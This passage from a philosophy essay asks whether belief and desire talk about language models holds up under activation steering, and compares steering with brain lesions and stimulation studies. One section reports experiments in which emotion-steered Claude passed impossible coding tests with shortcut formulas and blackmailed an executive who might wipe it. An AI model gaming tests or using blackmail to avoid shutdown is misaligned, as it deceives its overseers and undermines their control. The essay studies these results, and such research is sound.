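But winning would not show that models lack beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues point out that the astronomers who followed Copernicus replaced Ptolemy's theory but still accepted that his planets existed. Chemists, however, concluded that phlogiston, the substance an earlier theory had used to explain burning, did not exist. Whether we should conclude that models lack beliefs depends on what we were claiming when we said they had them.

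### Usefulness and interpretation

The weakest claim is that talk of beliefs and desires helps us predict what a model will do, which implies nothing about what is inside the model. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between pairs of profiles with graded attributes, and tested whether the attribute a model named as most important matched the one its choices indicated. A decision model they built purely from behavior predicted held-out choices well. It would be just as useful for predicting those choices even if it failed completely on a steered model.

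In *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies*, Dewhurst defends a similar reading of folk psychology, as a description of the coarse-grained behavior of whole persons. He counts it as an advantage that this reading will "insulate" folk psychology from changes in how neuroscientists classify brain functions. Horgan and Woodward use the same word for what they dislike in Dennett's view. But insulation is a fault only if someone claims that the stance describes more than behavior.

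Whether an attribution is useful also depends on what we use it for. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who wrote that attributing mental states to a machine is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, its behavior, or how to repair or improve it. Someone who recommends the stance for repairs is making a claim about what will happen when an engineer changes the machine. If the stance keeps misleading engineers who use steering to correct a model's faults, they have a fair reason to stop using it for repairs.

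Lederman and Mahowald are mainly interested in a stronger claim, interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions exactly when supposing that it is rational and has them gives a good explanation of its behavior. Dennett's remark that a reliably predictable system is a believer in the fullest sense belongs to this tradition. Roughly, a good explanation must be simple enough compared with its rivals, and predict accurately enough across a wide enough range of counterfactual circumstances, meaning ones that could have occurred but did not. An apple's supposed desire to reach the ground fails this test because gravity is just as simple and predicts more. A person's desire for coffee passes because an explanation from cell biology would be far more complicated, without enough added accuracy to justify it.

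In their own example, they told GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up a new name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was arrested and executed as the Terror ended. This description fits Robespierre. If we suppose the model intends the name to refer to him, we can predict how it would answer further questions about Starlight.

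These further questions change what the model reads, and Lederman and Mahowald do not say whether the circumstances should also include changes to its activations. The circumstances can't include every possible intervention, or people would not have beliefs either, since nobody can predict from a woman's desire for coffee what she will do if a surgeon stimulates her brain. But excluding all interventions would need some justification, because clamping a feature is something that could have happened but didn't, just like asking another question.

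The definition balances simplicity against accuracy, which suggests a way to treat interventions. A mechanistic account is much more complicated than a list of beliefs and desires, but its extra accuracy might make up for this if it also predicted what happens under steering. An interpretationist could therefore count interventions among the many relevant circumstances. Failures to predict behavior under intervention would then weaken the case for belief without settling the question, and they would matter more for a model that its operators often steer than for one that nobody ever alters.

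### Beliefs as separate inner causes

Realists about belief make the strongest claim, which Ramsey and colleagues illustrate with an example. Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. When she goes there, we assume that either desire might have caused the trip while the other did nothing, and that there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that folk psychology treats beliefs and desires as separate states that have meanings and cause behavior, which they call propositional modularity. On this view, people can also gain or lose beliefs one at a time, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

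We could test a claim like this by intervening. If Alice's wish to see her assistant is a separate cause, removing it should leave her wish to send e-mail intact, and she might go to the office anyway. If we removed both wishes and she had no other reason to go, we would expect her to stay away. Ramsey and colleagues asked what would follow if there were no separate internal state to remove, though they did not propose such an experiment.

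To illustrate this possibility, they trained a small neural network to classify 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also classified "Cats have legs" as true, although that proposition was not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same propositions and one more. The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the additional belief. Each connection helped to store many propositions, and information about each proposition was spread across the network. They argued that if human memory works like this, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them do not exist, but they took no position on whether it does.

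Egan replied that a state can be separate at one level of description without corresponding to a separate part at the level below. For example, the gene for sickle cell anemia has a distinct role in producing the disease, but the chemical structures that make up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cited a simple network in which a single representation could be added or deleted even though it was spread over many units. Similarly, steering lets a researcher move a model along one direction even though that direction can involve thousands of activations. Searching two networks for the part that holds an extra belief is therefore a poor test of whether the belief is separate, and trying to change that belief alone would be a better one.

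Even then, some other beliefs should change with it. Egan notes that someone who forgets he unplugged the phone must also forget that he unplugged something. A forecaster would have to list such consequences before the experiment to distinguish them from off-target effects.

Egan agrees that we ordinarily take beliefs to be inner causes. When we say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, we seem to use "because" as we do when we say that a fire started because an electrical system was overloaded. But Egan denies that we are committed to any view about how the brain realizes these causes. Children can competently attribute beliefs by about age six, without knowing anything about cognitive architecture. Her version of realism is therefore hard to refute by intervention. If a researcher removed what seemed to be Alice's desire and Alice behaved as before,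 the researcher might have removed the wrong thing. A run of successful interventions would support the attribution, but failures would first cast doubt on the researcher's map of the brain.

*In defence of folk psychology* (Jackson and Pettit, 1990) defines beliefs and desires by their role in our practice of reasoning back and forth between people's situations, attitudes and behavior. We have very strong evidence that people fit this practice, but nothing about the Taj Mahal does, so it has no beliefs. Jackson and Pettit expect a completed neuroscience to explain everything we do and to include beliefs in its explanation. By analogy, a mechanistic account that correctly predicted a steered model's behavior might be describing the model's beliefs, so its success would not count against the model having them. But the mechanistic and belief-based accounts can be reconciled in this way only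 if some internal state fills the role of a belief. If researchers understood a model completely and found no state they could alter to produce the effects we would expect from changing a particular belief, they would have good reason to doubt that the model had that belief.

### Criteria for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turned this kind of realism into criteria researchers can apply. They accept that many theories of belief do not require any particular inner representation. They looked inside models because they thought the behavioral evidence was too thin and because researchers can inspect and change every activation. The work on inferring beliefs from choices weakens the first reason but not the second.

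Researchers usually look for beliefs with a probe, a small separate model that they train to tell from the activations alone whether a statement is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like belief, and each is a matter of degree:

- Accuracy: what the probe reads should mostly be true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
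- Coherence: the beliefs should be roughly consistent with each other, and should not change when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should use the representation as one would use a belief when it works out what to write.

Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Other researchers had trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because many things besides a model's own beliefs are coherent. For example, what most Westerners believe might be coherent enough.

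Testing for use requires intervention because a probe can only show that the activations contain some information, not that the model relies on it. A researcher has to change the representation and see whether the model's answers change appropriately. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a rainy day, then pushing the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which gives some protection, this is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. A forecaster would make the same prediction by supposing that the model had lost one belief and kept everything else. The test therefore applies belief-desire reasoning to an altered model, and Dennett's defenders say that such reasoning doesn't cover altered models.

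The prediction is less certain than it looks, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a truthful model and a deceptive one would both do better with more true beliefs but would behave quite differently. Predictions about grammar are easier to test. If a researcher edits the representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should become more likely to continue with "is".

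Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads to find directions that separate true from false statements. Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was moderate. Training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the results support attributing beliefs to language models on some standard philosophical accounts.

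This supports realism, and the support comes partly from the kind of test that Dennett's defenders want to exclude. But a reliable change in behavior is weaker evidence than the right change, because steering a model toward falsity might also change its answers by making it more careless. Friedman and Duede (2026) add in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. Acceptance also guides behavior and can be fairly coherent, so it might meet the same criteria. To distinguish it from belief, they would vary the evidence and the practical stakes and observe the model's behavior in many settings. Intervention would then be only part of the case for belief, even for a realist.

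### Small disturbances

Dennett's own account of why beliefs are real commits him to the view that the patterns they pick out survive some physical interference. In a passage from *True Believers*, reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he imagines Martians who can predict all human behavior from physics alone. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and foresee every movement of his fingers on the telephone. Dennett thinks they would still miss something objective if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. He describes the patterns we pick out with beliefs and desires as "absorbing physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random".

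He makes the same point with a telephone call. A woman hears that her husband is bringing his boss home, and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating many details, including how the car will slow down at an intersection and avoid a collision.

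If a language model's behavior shows a pattern of the kind Dennett describes, then small disturbances inside the model should leave most of its sensible behavior intact. This extends Dennett's claim, since his examples of disturbances involve fingers and traffic, and he allowed that the patterns were not quite inexorable. The prediction applies best to changes that "might as well be considered random". A steering vector for the Golden Gate Bridge isn't random, so the clearest test would add small vectors in random directions. If a model failed this test, Dennett's defenders couldn't easily excuse the failure as a malfunction or a short-circuit, because he cites the patterns' ability to absorb disturbances as a reason to think they are real.

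There is some evidence of absorption inside models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses "belief" for a model's estimate of the hidden state of a process that generates a sequence. The researchers altered a part of this estimate that made no difference to the next token, and compared the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Later layers largely undid changes to the belief made in the first half of the layers, but changes made in the second half tended to persist. The models undid random changes from more starting layers than changes to the belief. Most of the models followed this pattern, but the Gemma family did not. The experiment bears only indirectly on Dennett's prediction, because it measured activations, and a model could restore its activations without behaving sensibly.

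The test also needs a standard for what counts as a small change, and steering strength alone does not provide one. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that when Llama-3.2 estimates the parameters of a normal distribution from examples, its estimates lie along curved surfaces in activation space. Standard steering moves the activations in a straight line, which takes them off these surfaces and into states unlike those the examples produced. A researcher could instead call a change small if it moves the activations no further than rewording the question usually does. She would have to set the threshold before looking at the answers, because otherwise a defender of the stance could dismiss any change that spoiled the answers as too large.

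Passing this test would be only weak evidence that a model has beliefs, because many systems without beliefs also tolerate small disturbances. Failure would be more serious, because if tiny random changes regularly led a model to recommend spending $10 on a yacht, its sensible answers would depend on exact internal details that Dennett said should not matter, and the forecaster's earlier success would look much more like luck.

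## The case that some interventions can be predicted in mental terms

If a researcher makes a small random change inside a model, a forecaster can only ask whether the model will carry on as before. But if the researcher clamps a feature with a clear meaning, the forecaster can ask what the model will now believe or want. On the third position, the answer may be all the forecaster needs to predict what the model will do, because she can work out what a rational agent with that belief or desire would do, much as she would for a person who had just heard some news.

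*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adopts Dennett's predictive standard for belief, which suits this position. By this standard, if we can predict a clamped model's behavior by attributing a new belief to it, the model has that belief while the clamp is on, even though it had no reason to adopt it.

### A feature for errors in code

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt" in a short program. It responded to this mistake in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in walking directions. It also responded to division by zero and to functions that received unsuitable input, so they concluded that it represented a broad range of errors in code.

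They then clamped the feature in both directions. First they showed the model a correct Python function that adds two numbers, applied to 1 and 2, and held the feature at three times its maximum. The model wrote an error message instead of the answer, 3. Next they used the misspelled version of the function, which makes Python stop with an error. The unaltered model wrote out that error, but with the feature held at minus five times its maximum, the model answered 3.

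We could have predicted an error message in the first case by supposing that the model believed there was a bug, and the 3 in the second by supposing that it had overlooked the bug. Neither supposition would have let us predict which error the model would report. It reported, oddly, that Python cannot add an integer to an integer. A competent programmer who felt sure that something was wrong would look for a mistake the code might contain, but any explanation of an error in flawless code will be a bad one.

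Another result is harder to interpret. The researchers added a marker for a new line of code to the end of the faulty program, and again held the feature at a large negative value. This time the model wrote the function out again with the spelling corrected. A programmer who thought the function was fine would have no reason to rewrite it, although he might correct a misprint without noticing if he copied it out. A programmer who wanted to remove errors would correct the spelling, but he wouldn't have overlooked the mistake. Templeton and colleagues caution that this result depends on details of the prompt.

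A forecaster could also predict the error message and its absence just as well without attributing beliefs to the model. She would only need to suppose that raising the feature makes text about errors more likely and lowering it makes such text less likely. Attributing a belief does better only if it predicts something further, for example that the model will advise against running the correct program or bet that the program will fail a test. The addition feature described earlier gives a little more support for attributing beliefs, because the clamped model's explanation agreed with its wrong answer.

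### Examples as evidence and steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues make the most detailed attempt to predict steering in terms of belief. Suppose we want a model to answer questions as someone interested in music would. We could fill the prompt with examples of such answers, or we could add a steering vector. Bigelow and colleagues propose that both methods change how strongly the model believes in a concept, which in this case is the persona of someone interested in music. The examples are evidence for the persona. Steering changes the prior, which is how strongly the model believes in the persona before it considers any evidence.

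Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, can be written as a sum of logarithms:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

Here x is the prompt. The left side is the log odds on c after the model has read the prompt. On the right, the prior log odds come first, followed by the weight of the evidence. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, but earlier work had found that each further example adds less. Bigelow and colleagues allow for this with an exponent below one. They also assume that steering adds an amount proportional to its strength, which gives

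$$\log o(c \mid x) = a \cdot m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where o(c|x) is the odds on c given the prompt, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The researchers estimate the other four quantities from the model's behavior. The log odds with no steering and no examples are b, and each unit of steering strength adds a. The first example adds γ, and α, which lies between 0 and 1, determines how quickly later examples lose their force. Log odds of L correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)), so at zero the model is evenly divided between c and c′.

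Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which c overtakes c′:

$$N^*(m) = \left[-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In an invented example with b = −4, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of N. Without steering, the model needs 4² = 16 examples to reach the crossover. A steering strength of 1 raises the starting log odds from −4 to −2, so the model needs only 2² = 4 examples. If we steer away from the persona at a strength of −1, the log odds start at −6 and it needs 6² = 36.

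The effect of the same vector also depends on how much evidence the model already has:

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of c without steering | Probability of c at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 64 | 98% | nearly 100% |

We would expect much the same of a person, since a slight bias matters most when the evidence is finely balanced and little when the person is already convinced. A forecaster who knew only that a vector had something to do with music could not predict this pattern.

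To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues asked models whether various statements were things they would say. The persona's answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector could not succeed just by making one answer more likely. They used up to 128 examples and averaged the model's probability of giving the persona's answer over 100 random sequences of examples. For each model and persona, they fitted the four quantities to 725 of these averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples.

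They then left out the results for a few neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted the equation to the rest, and predicted the missing results. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions and results had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas that models usually reject, including moral nihilism. For the crossover points, the correlation was 0.97. The correlation across steering strengths and numbers of examples was about as high in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

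The correlation was lower but still high, at 0.87, for personas that models accept more readily, such as someone interested in science or music. The equation also worked for a task without personas, in which the model had to label sentences about finance as positive, neutral or negative, but with the meanings of the labels switched around. Examples taught the model the new scheme, and a steering vector pushed it toward the new scheme or back toward the ordinary one. The correlation for this task was 0.96.

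### What "belief" means in this model

These results show that a researcher can use the same few quantities to predict a model's behavior with and without steering. It is less clear that they show a forecaster can start from a description of the changed belief and work out what follows, as the third position requires. Bigelow and colleagues estimated a, the effect of steering, from the behavior of steered models. Most of the steering strengths they left out of the fitting also lay between strengths they had included, where any smooth curve that fitted the other results might predict well.

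A harder test would be to predict the combined effect of steering and examples from measurements of each alone. The researcher would estimate b, γ and α from the unsteered model, and a from steering with no examples in the prompt. In the invented case, she would have to predict a crossover at four examples before anyone had steered the model with any examples in its prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues also use the word "belief" in a thin sense. They assume that the model's degree of belief in a persona equals its probability of giving the persona's answer, so they have no separate measure of the belief. Anything that added a fixed amount to the log odds of that answer would fit their equation equally well, whether or not we would call it a change of belief. In a summary for general readers, they describe steering more modestly, as a nudge to the model's "prior tendency toward or away from a behavior".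 Believing in a persona is also not much like believing that it will rain. If a model gives more weight to an interest in music, we might just as naturally say that it now likes music or is playing a music lover.

Smolin and Wilder set a stricter test for belief. They posed the same decision in three ways: by giving the AI model a probability above which it should act, by stating how much worse one mistake would be than the other, or by offering a bet. They fitted their own model to the answers from two of these framings and used it to predict the answers from the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable AI models, even in a subject left out of the fitting.

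A steering experiment could use the same design. A researcher would steer a model toward believing that a patient has kidney disease, measure the change in the probability it states, and use that change to predict which tests it will order and which bets it will accept. If the stated probability rose but the decisions stayed the same, it would be misleading to say that she had changed the model's belief about the patient.

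Interpreting steering as a change in the prior also depends on an assumption about how models represent concepts. Bigelow and colleagues suppose that a model's activations are a sum of concept directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, and that the log odds on a concept rise linearly with distance along its direction. If so, adding a given multiple of the direction changes the log odds by the same amount whatever the text says. They therefore treat steering as a change in the prior, which is also independent of the evidence in the prompt.

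The assumption holds only within limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering had the predicted effect at strengths between −3 and 3 for some personas, and only between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. At much greater strengths, even after many examples, the probability of the persona's answer moved toward 50%, the same as guessing. According to the equation, strong steering toward a persona should have made that answer almost certain. Belief-desire reasoning wouldn't predict a move toward 50% either, because strengthening someone's conviction doesn't normally make him answer at random. A forecaster therefore has to learn from experiment how far she can trust the mental description.

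In some models, such as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent beliefs in some other way, that the method may have failed to find a good vector, or that the models may not represent the concept. Only the last possibility would be a problem for attributing that belief, since the other two concern the researchers' choice of method.

### Whether the model goes on to use what was changed

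A steering vector might change something the model then reasons from, or it might just push the model toward a particular answer. To tell these apart, Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained models on a task in which they knew exactly what should follow from a change (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026). The model read a series of moves and wrote down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves.

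After the model's text gave the bit as 0, for example, the researchers changed the activations at that token to resemble those for 1, without changing the text. A model that now took the bit to be 1 should apply the next move to 1. In cases where the two values led to different results, the models' answers matched this prediction 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. Edits of the same kind in random directions produced the predicted answer only about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match.

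Shih and colleagues describe this as a change of computational state and don't call it a belief. But a forecaster told only that the model now took the bit to be 1 could have worked out its next step from the rules of the task, even though the text still gave the bit as 0. This is a very simple case of what the third position claims. The models were specially trained to write down and use the state, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models treat their beliefs the same way.

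By contrast, Shih and colleagues found that ordinary steering partly restored the right answers after they scrambled the examples in a prompt so that these no longer demonstrated the task. They built the steering vectors by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads. They tested Qwen on putting verbs into the past tense and Llama on translating English into Spanish.

If steering had recreated the state that correct examples produce, copying that state from a run with correct examples should also have worked. But copying it at one layer produced less than 2% of the improvement that came from copying it at that layer and every later one. The steering vectors that worked were also 77 times as large as the median natural difference between the two runs in Qwen, and 26 times as large in Llama. Vectors scaled down to the natural size had little effect.

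This makes it harder to accept Bigelow and colleagues' suggestion that examples and steering are two ways of changing the same inner belief. It should trouble a realist about belief more than a follower of Dennett. But the evidence covers only two combinations of model and task, and Bigelow and colleagues made their vectors differently.

We can also ask whether changing a belief affects the conclusions that depend on it. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied stories like one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker replaces it with almond milk while she isn't looking. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but when Mistral-7B was asked about beliefs in such stories, it often answered as though the character knew everything the reader knew. Zhu and colleagues found directions in the model's activations that separated what was true from what the character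 believed, and shifted the activations along those directions.

In stories where the character had a false belief, steering in one of these directions raised the model's accuracy about the character's belief from 33% to 66%, but its accuracy about the character's next action only from 30% to 41%. Steering in a random direction made almost no difference to either. If the model had come to a better view of what Noor believed, we would expect it to predict her actions better too, and to some extent it did. The smaller improvement on actions is not strong evidence against the mental description, because even the unaltered GPT-4 did noticeably worse on actions than on beliefs. But steering also lowered Mistral's accuracy from 95% to 85% in stories where the character's belief was true, so it seems to have pushed the model toward attributing false beliefs in general.

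### Preferences and emotions

For desires, the closest work is on emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who each felt one of 171 emotions, and used the model's activations on those stories to find a direction for each emotion. They then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time, such as formatting tables or brainstorming without constraints, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess.

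Next, they steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. In chess, a player with a 212-point lead would be expected to score about 77% of the available points.

Before steering, the researchers measured how closely the activity of each emotion's direction followed the model's preferences. Across 35 emotions, this measurement correlated at 0.85 with the effect of steering on those preferences. A forecaster could have used data from the unaltered model to estimate which emotions would make an activity more attractive. Even without those data, most people would guess that bliss makes an activity more appealing and hostility less so.

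Steering may not have changed what the model wanted. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to describe defrauding elderly people of their savings, steering with the blissful direction at a strength of 0.3 led it to call this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength they had used in the test of preferences, it talked about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. A model that chooses a steered activity might have a new desire for it or a mistaken belief about what it is, so a forecaster would have to ask the model what it thinks it is choosing.

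Another experiment supports the third position more clearly. The researchers gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than Python allows. The numbers in each test list were evenly spaced, so a program could pass with a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. Without steering, Claude took this shortcut 30% of the time. It did so every time when the researchers added a little of the "desperate" direction, and never when they subtracted the same amount. Across seven such tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time under strong steering against desperation and about 70% of the time under strong steering toward it.

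In one published example, the steered model took the shortcut, but its text showed no sign of desperation. The researchers' description of the intervention therefore gave a forecaster useful information that she couldn't have got by reading the model's reasoning. She could reason, as she would about a person, that someone desperate to pass a test is more likely to cheat. Someone who expected the steering only to produce desperate-sounding words would have predicted less accurately.

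Anger had a less regular effect. In another test, Claude played an email assistant who learned that an executive might be about to wipe it and was having an affair. A small amount of the "angry" direction made Claude more likely to blackmail him, but larger amounts made blackmail less likely again. At high strengths, Claude sometimes told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing to threaten him with. The mental description helps explain this turning point, since furious people often ruin their own plans, but it would have been hard to predict from it how much anger would be too much.

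Sofroniew and colleagues do not conclude that Claude feels any of these emotions. The same directions respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, and the researchers found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant. The directions mostly followed the emotion relevant to what the model was about to write, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. A forecaster who thinks of the steered model as a desperate person may therefore predict its next decision well but be wrong about how long the desperation will last.

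## Whether everyday psychology really says nothing about altered brains

A stroke in part of the left visual cortex can leave a man able to write a letter but unable to read it back. His family could not have predicted this from what they knew of his beliefs and wishes, and nobody would blame them. Defenders of the intentional stance want its failures excused in the same way when a researcher alters a language model. But the family will keep predicting what the man does after he comes home, and some of those predictions may be right.

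### Deficits that nobody would have forecast

The philosopher Kathleen Wilkes takes this condition, pure alexia, as her main example in *More Brain Lesions* (1980). The patient talks normally and can recognize a word if someone traces its letters on his palm. Many patients can still read numbers, even Roman ones, so one might read "DIX" as 509 but not as a syllable. One man could no longer read English, his native language, but still knew some French and Latin, and took the word "post" to be the Latin for "after". Patients nearly always lose the ability to name colors on sight too, though they can sort colors and tell you the color of a banana.

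Neuropsychologists can explain why words and colors are lost together. We learn to identify both by sight alone, and the lesion has cut the route from the working part of the visual cortex to the language areas. Seeing a hammer or a number also evokes memories of touch or sound, which reach the language areas by another route. This explanation doesn't involve beliefs or desires. Wilkes thinks it is no longer useful even to ask whether such a man can read, because our ordinary labels for mental abilities "tend to disintegrate". She concludes that we have to drop the intentional stance to understand these failures, just as only a technician can explain the odd moves of a damaged chess computer.

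This is close to what Dennett's defenders want to say about language models. But Wilkes also thinks everyday terms are the best we have for explaining what a particular person does on a particular occasion, and her cases suggest that such explanations can still work after a brain lesion. One patient could not identify a single letter on a chart or write one on command, yet he frequently wrote home to his mother, and we don't need neuropsychology to understand why he wrote to her.

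Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the nerve fibers that connect the two halves of the brain. Wilkes describes a patient who has had this operation and says that the screw in his left hand is a matchbox. If asked to pick out a picture of the object with that hand, he points to the picture of a screw. No one could have worked this out from his beliefs before the operation. Yet each half of the brain can make inferences and choices without the other. If we say that one half knows about the screw and the other does not, we can predict both what he says and where he points. We are still using belief-desire reasoning, but we need an anatomist to tell us which half controls the hand.

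Researchers disagree about how far the operation divides the mind. In *A divided mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) described a patient, P.S., who had extensive language abilities in both hemispheres and seemed to them to have two sets of conscious processes. The Psychologist reports that Yair Pinto's team tested two patients over several years and found signs that each patient's consciousness remained unified. In *Consciousness and Commissurotomy* (1978), Wilkes had already argued that philosophers overestimate how much the operation threatens the ordinary concept of a person. The prediction about the screw doesn't depend on who is right, since it requires only that what one half of the brain learns can guide the left hand without the patient being able to say it.

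### Reasoning from odd premises

In 1914 the neurologist Joseph Babinski described patients who were paralyzed on one side and did not believe it. According to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, such patients say they can raise the affected arm, walk or climb stairs, and some claim to have just made a movement when they have not. Everyday psychology gives us no reason to expect that a stroke that paralyzes someone's arm will also leave them unaware of the paralysis.

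Psychiatrists did try to explain the denial in mental terms. For more than three decades from the 1950s, the leading theory was that patients denied their paralysis because they could not bear it. But the denial mostly follows damage to the right half of the brain, as Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025) note in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, and purely motivational theories cannot properly explain this. Someone whose right arm is paralyzed by damage to the left hemisphere has just as strong a motive for denying it.

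What the patients do next is easier to explain. Langer and Bogousslavsky retell Seneca's story of a woman who had suddenly gone blind without knowing it and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. Her request makes sense if she thinks her eyes are working. Similarly, some paralyzed patients blame a sprain or a fracture, as any of us might if an arm stopped moving and we felt sure we were not paralyzed. A nurse who knows that a patient believes she can walk has good reason to watch for a fall.

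This reasoning has limits. A doctor who shows a patient that her arm doesn't move would normally expect her to change her mind, but these patients often don't. Some give explanations with no discernible logic. Others admit that they are paralyzed but still expect to manage everything they did before. Churchland had grounds for listing mental illness among the failures of folk psychology, but he could have distinguished the onset of a strange belief from the conduct that follows it. Everyday psychology fails badly at predicting the onset of denial of paralysis, but it predicts the conduct that follows much better, though unevenly.

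### Making a monkey see more motion

Electrical stimulation is a better comparison for steering than strokes are, because nobody chooses what a stroke damages. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) trained rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots on a screen. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions while the rest moved at random. The monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights and got a drink if it was right.

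The researchers had placed an electrode in an area of the visual cortex where neighboring neurons respond to the same direction of motion. They first recorded which direction the neurons at the electrode responded to most strongly. On a random half of the trials, they passed a weak current of 10 microamps through the electrode for as long as the dots were visible.

They did this at 62 sites in three monkeys. The current had a statistically significant effect on the monkeys' answers at 30 of the sites, and at 29 of these it pushed them toward the direction that the neurons preferred. The effect was as large as if an extra 7.7% of the dots had moved that way at one site, and an extra 20.1% at another. In one experiment, stimulating sites only a quarter of a millimeter apart pushed the answers in opposite directions. When the researchers showed the dots in a part of the visual field that the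 stimulated neurons did not cover, the effect became much weaker or vanished.

Suppose we tell a forecaster only that the monkey now seems to see more upward motion. She would correctly predict that it will answer "up" more often, especially when few dots move together. But she would do just as well if we told her only that the current makes the monkey more likely to look at the light for "up". To show that the mental description is more useful, she needs to use it to predict something she couldn't predict from the second description.

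Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, provide a suitable test. They repeated the experiment with two monkeys. On half the trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkey could take a smaller but certain reward instead of choosing a direction. Without stimulation, the monkeys took the certain reward more often when the motion was weak or brief, as we would expect of anyone who was unsure.

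If the current makes a monkey see more upward motion, the monkey should become more confident when the dots really move up and less confident when they move down. As predicted, with the current on, the monkeys took the safe option less often when the dots moved in the neurons' preferred direction and more often when they moved the opposite way. Across 63 sites, the shift in the monkeys' bets correlated at 0.87 with the shift in their choices. Adding real motion to the display had much the same effects as the current. Fetsch and colleagues point out that we don't know what the monkeys experienced, but the forecaster can predict the bets without knowing this.

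She would do worse with a stronger current. At eight sites in one of the monkeys, the researchers also tried 75 microamps, which probably activates neurons that prefer many different directions. This monkey became less accurate and took the safe option on 49% of trials, compared with 45% without the current. "It sees more upward motion" no longer describes the monkey's behavior, though "it can't see the motion clearly" describes it fairly well.

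### Hunger and the intention to move

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training*, Aponte and colleagues (2011) manipulated a motive in mice rather than a perception. They made a group of neurons in the hypothalamus sensitive to light, so that a flash would switch them on. Activating only 800 of these neurons made mice eat voraciously within minutes. The mice ate more when the researchers activated more neurons or used faster or longer stimulation. They chose food over drink, although they had no training and had never experienced the stimulation.

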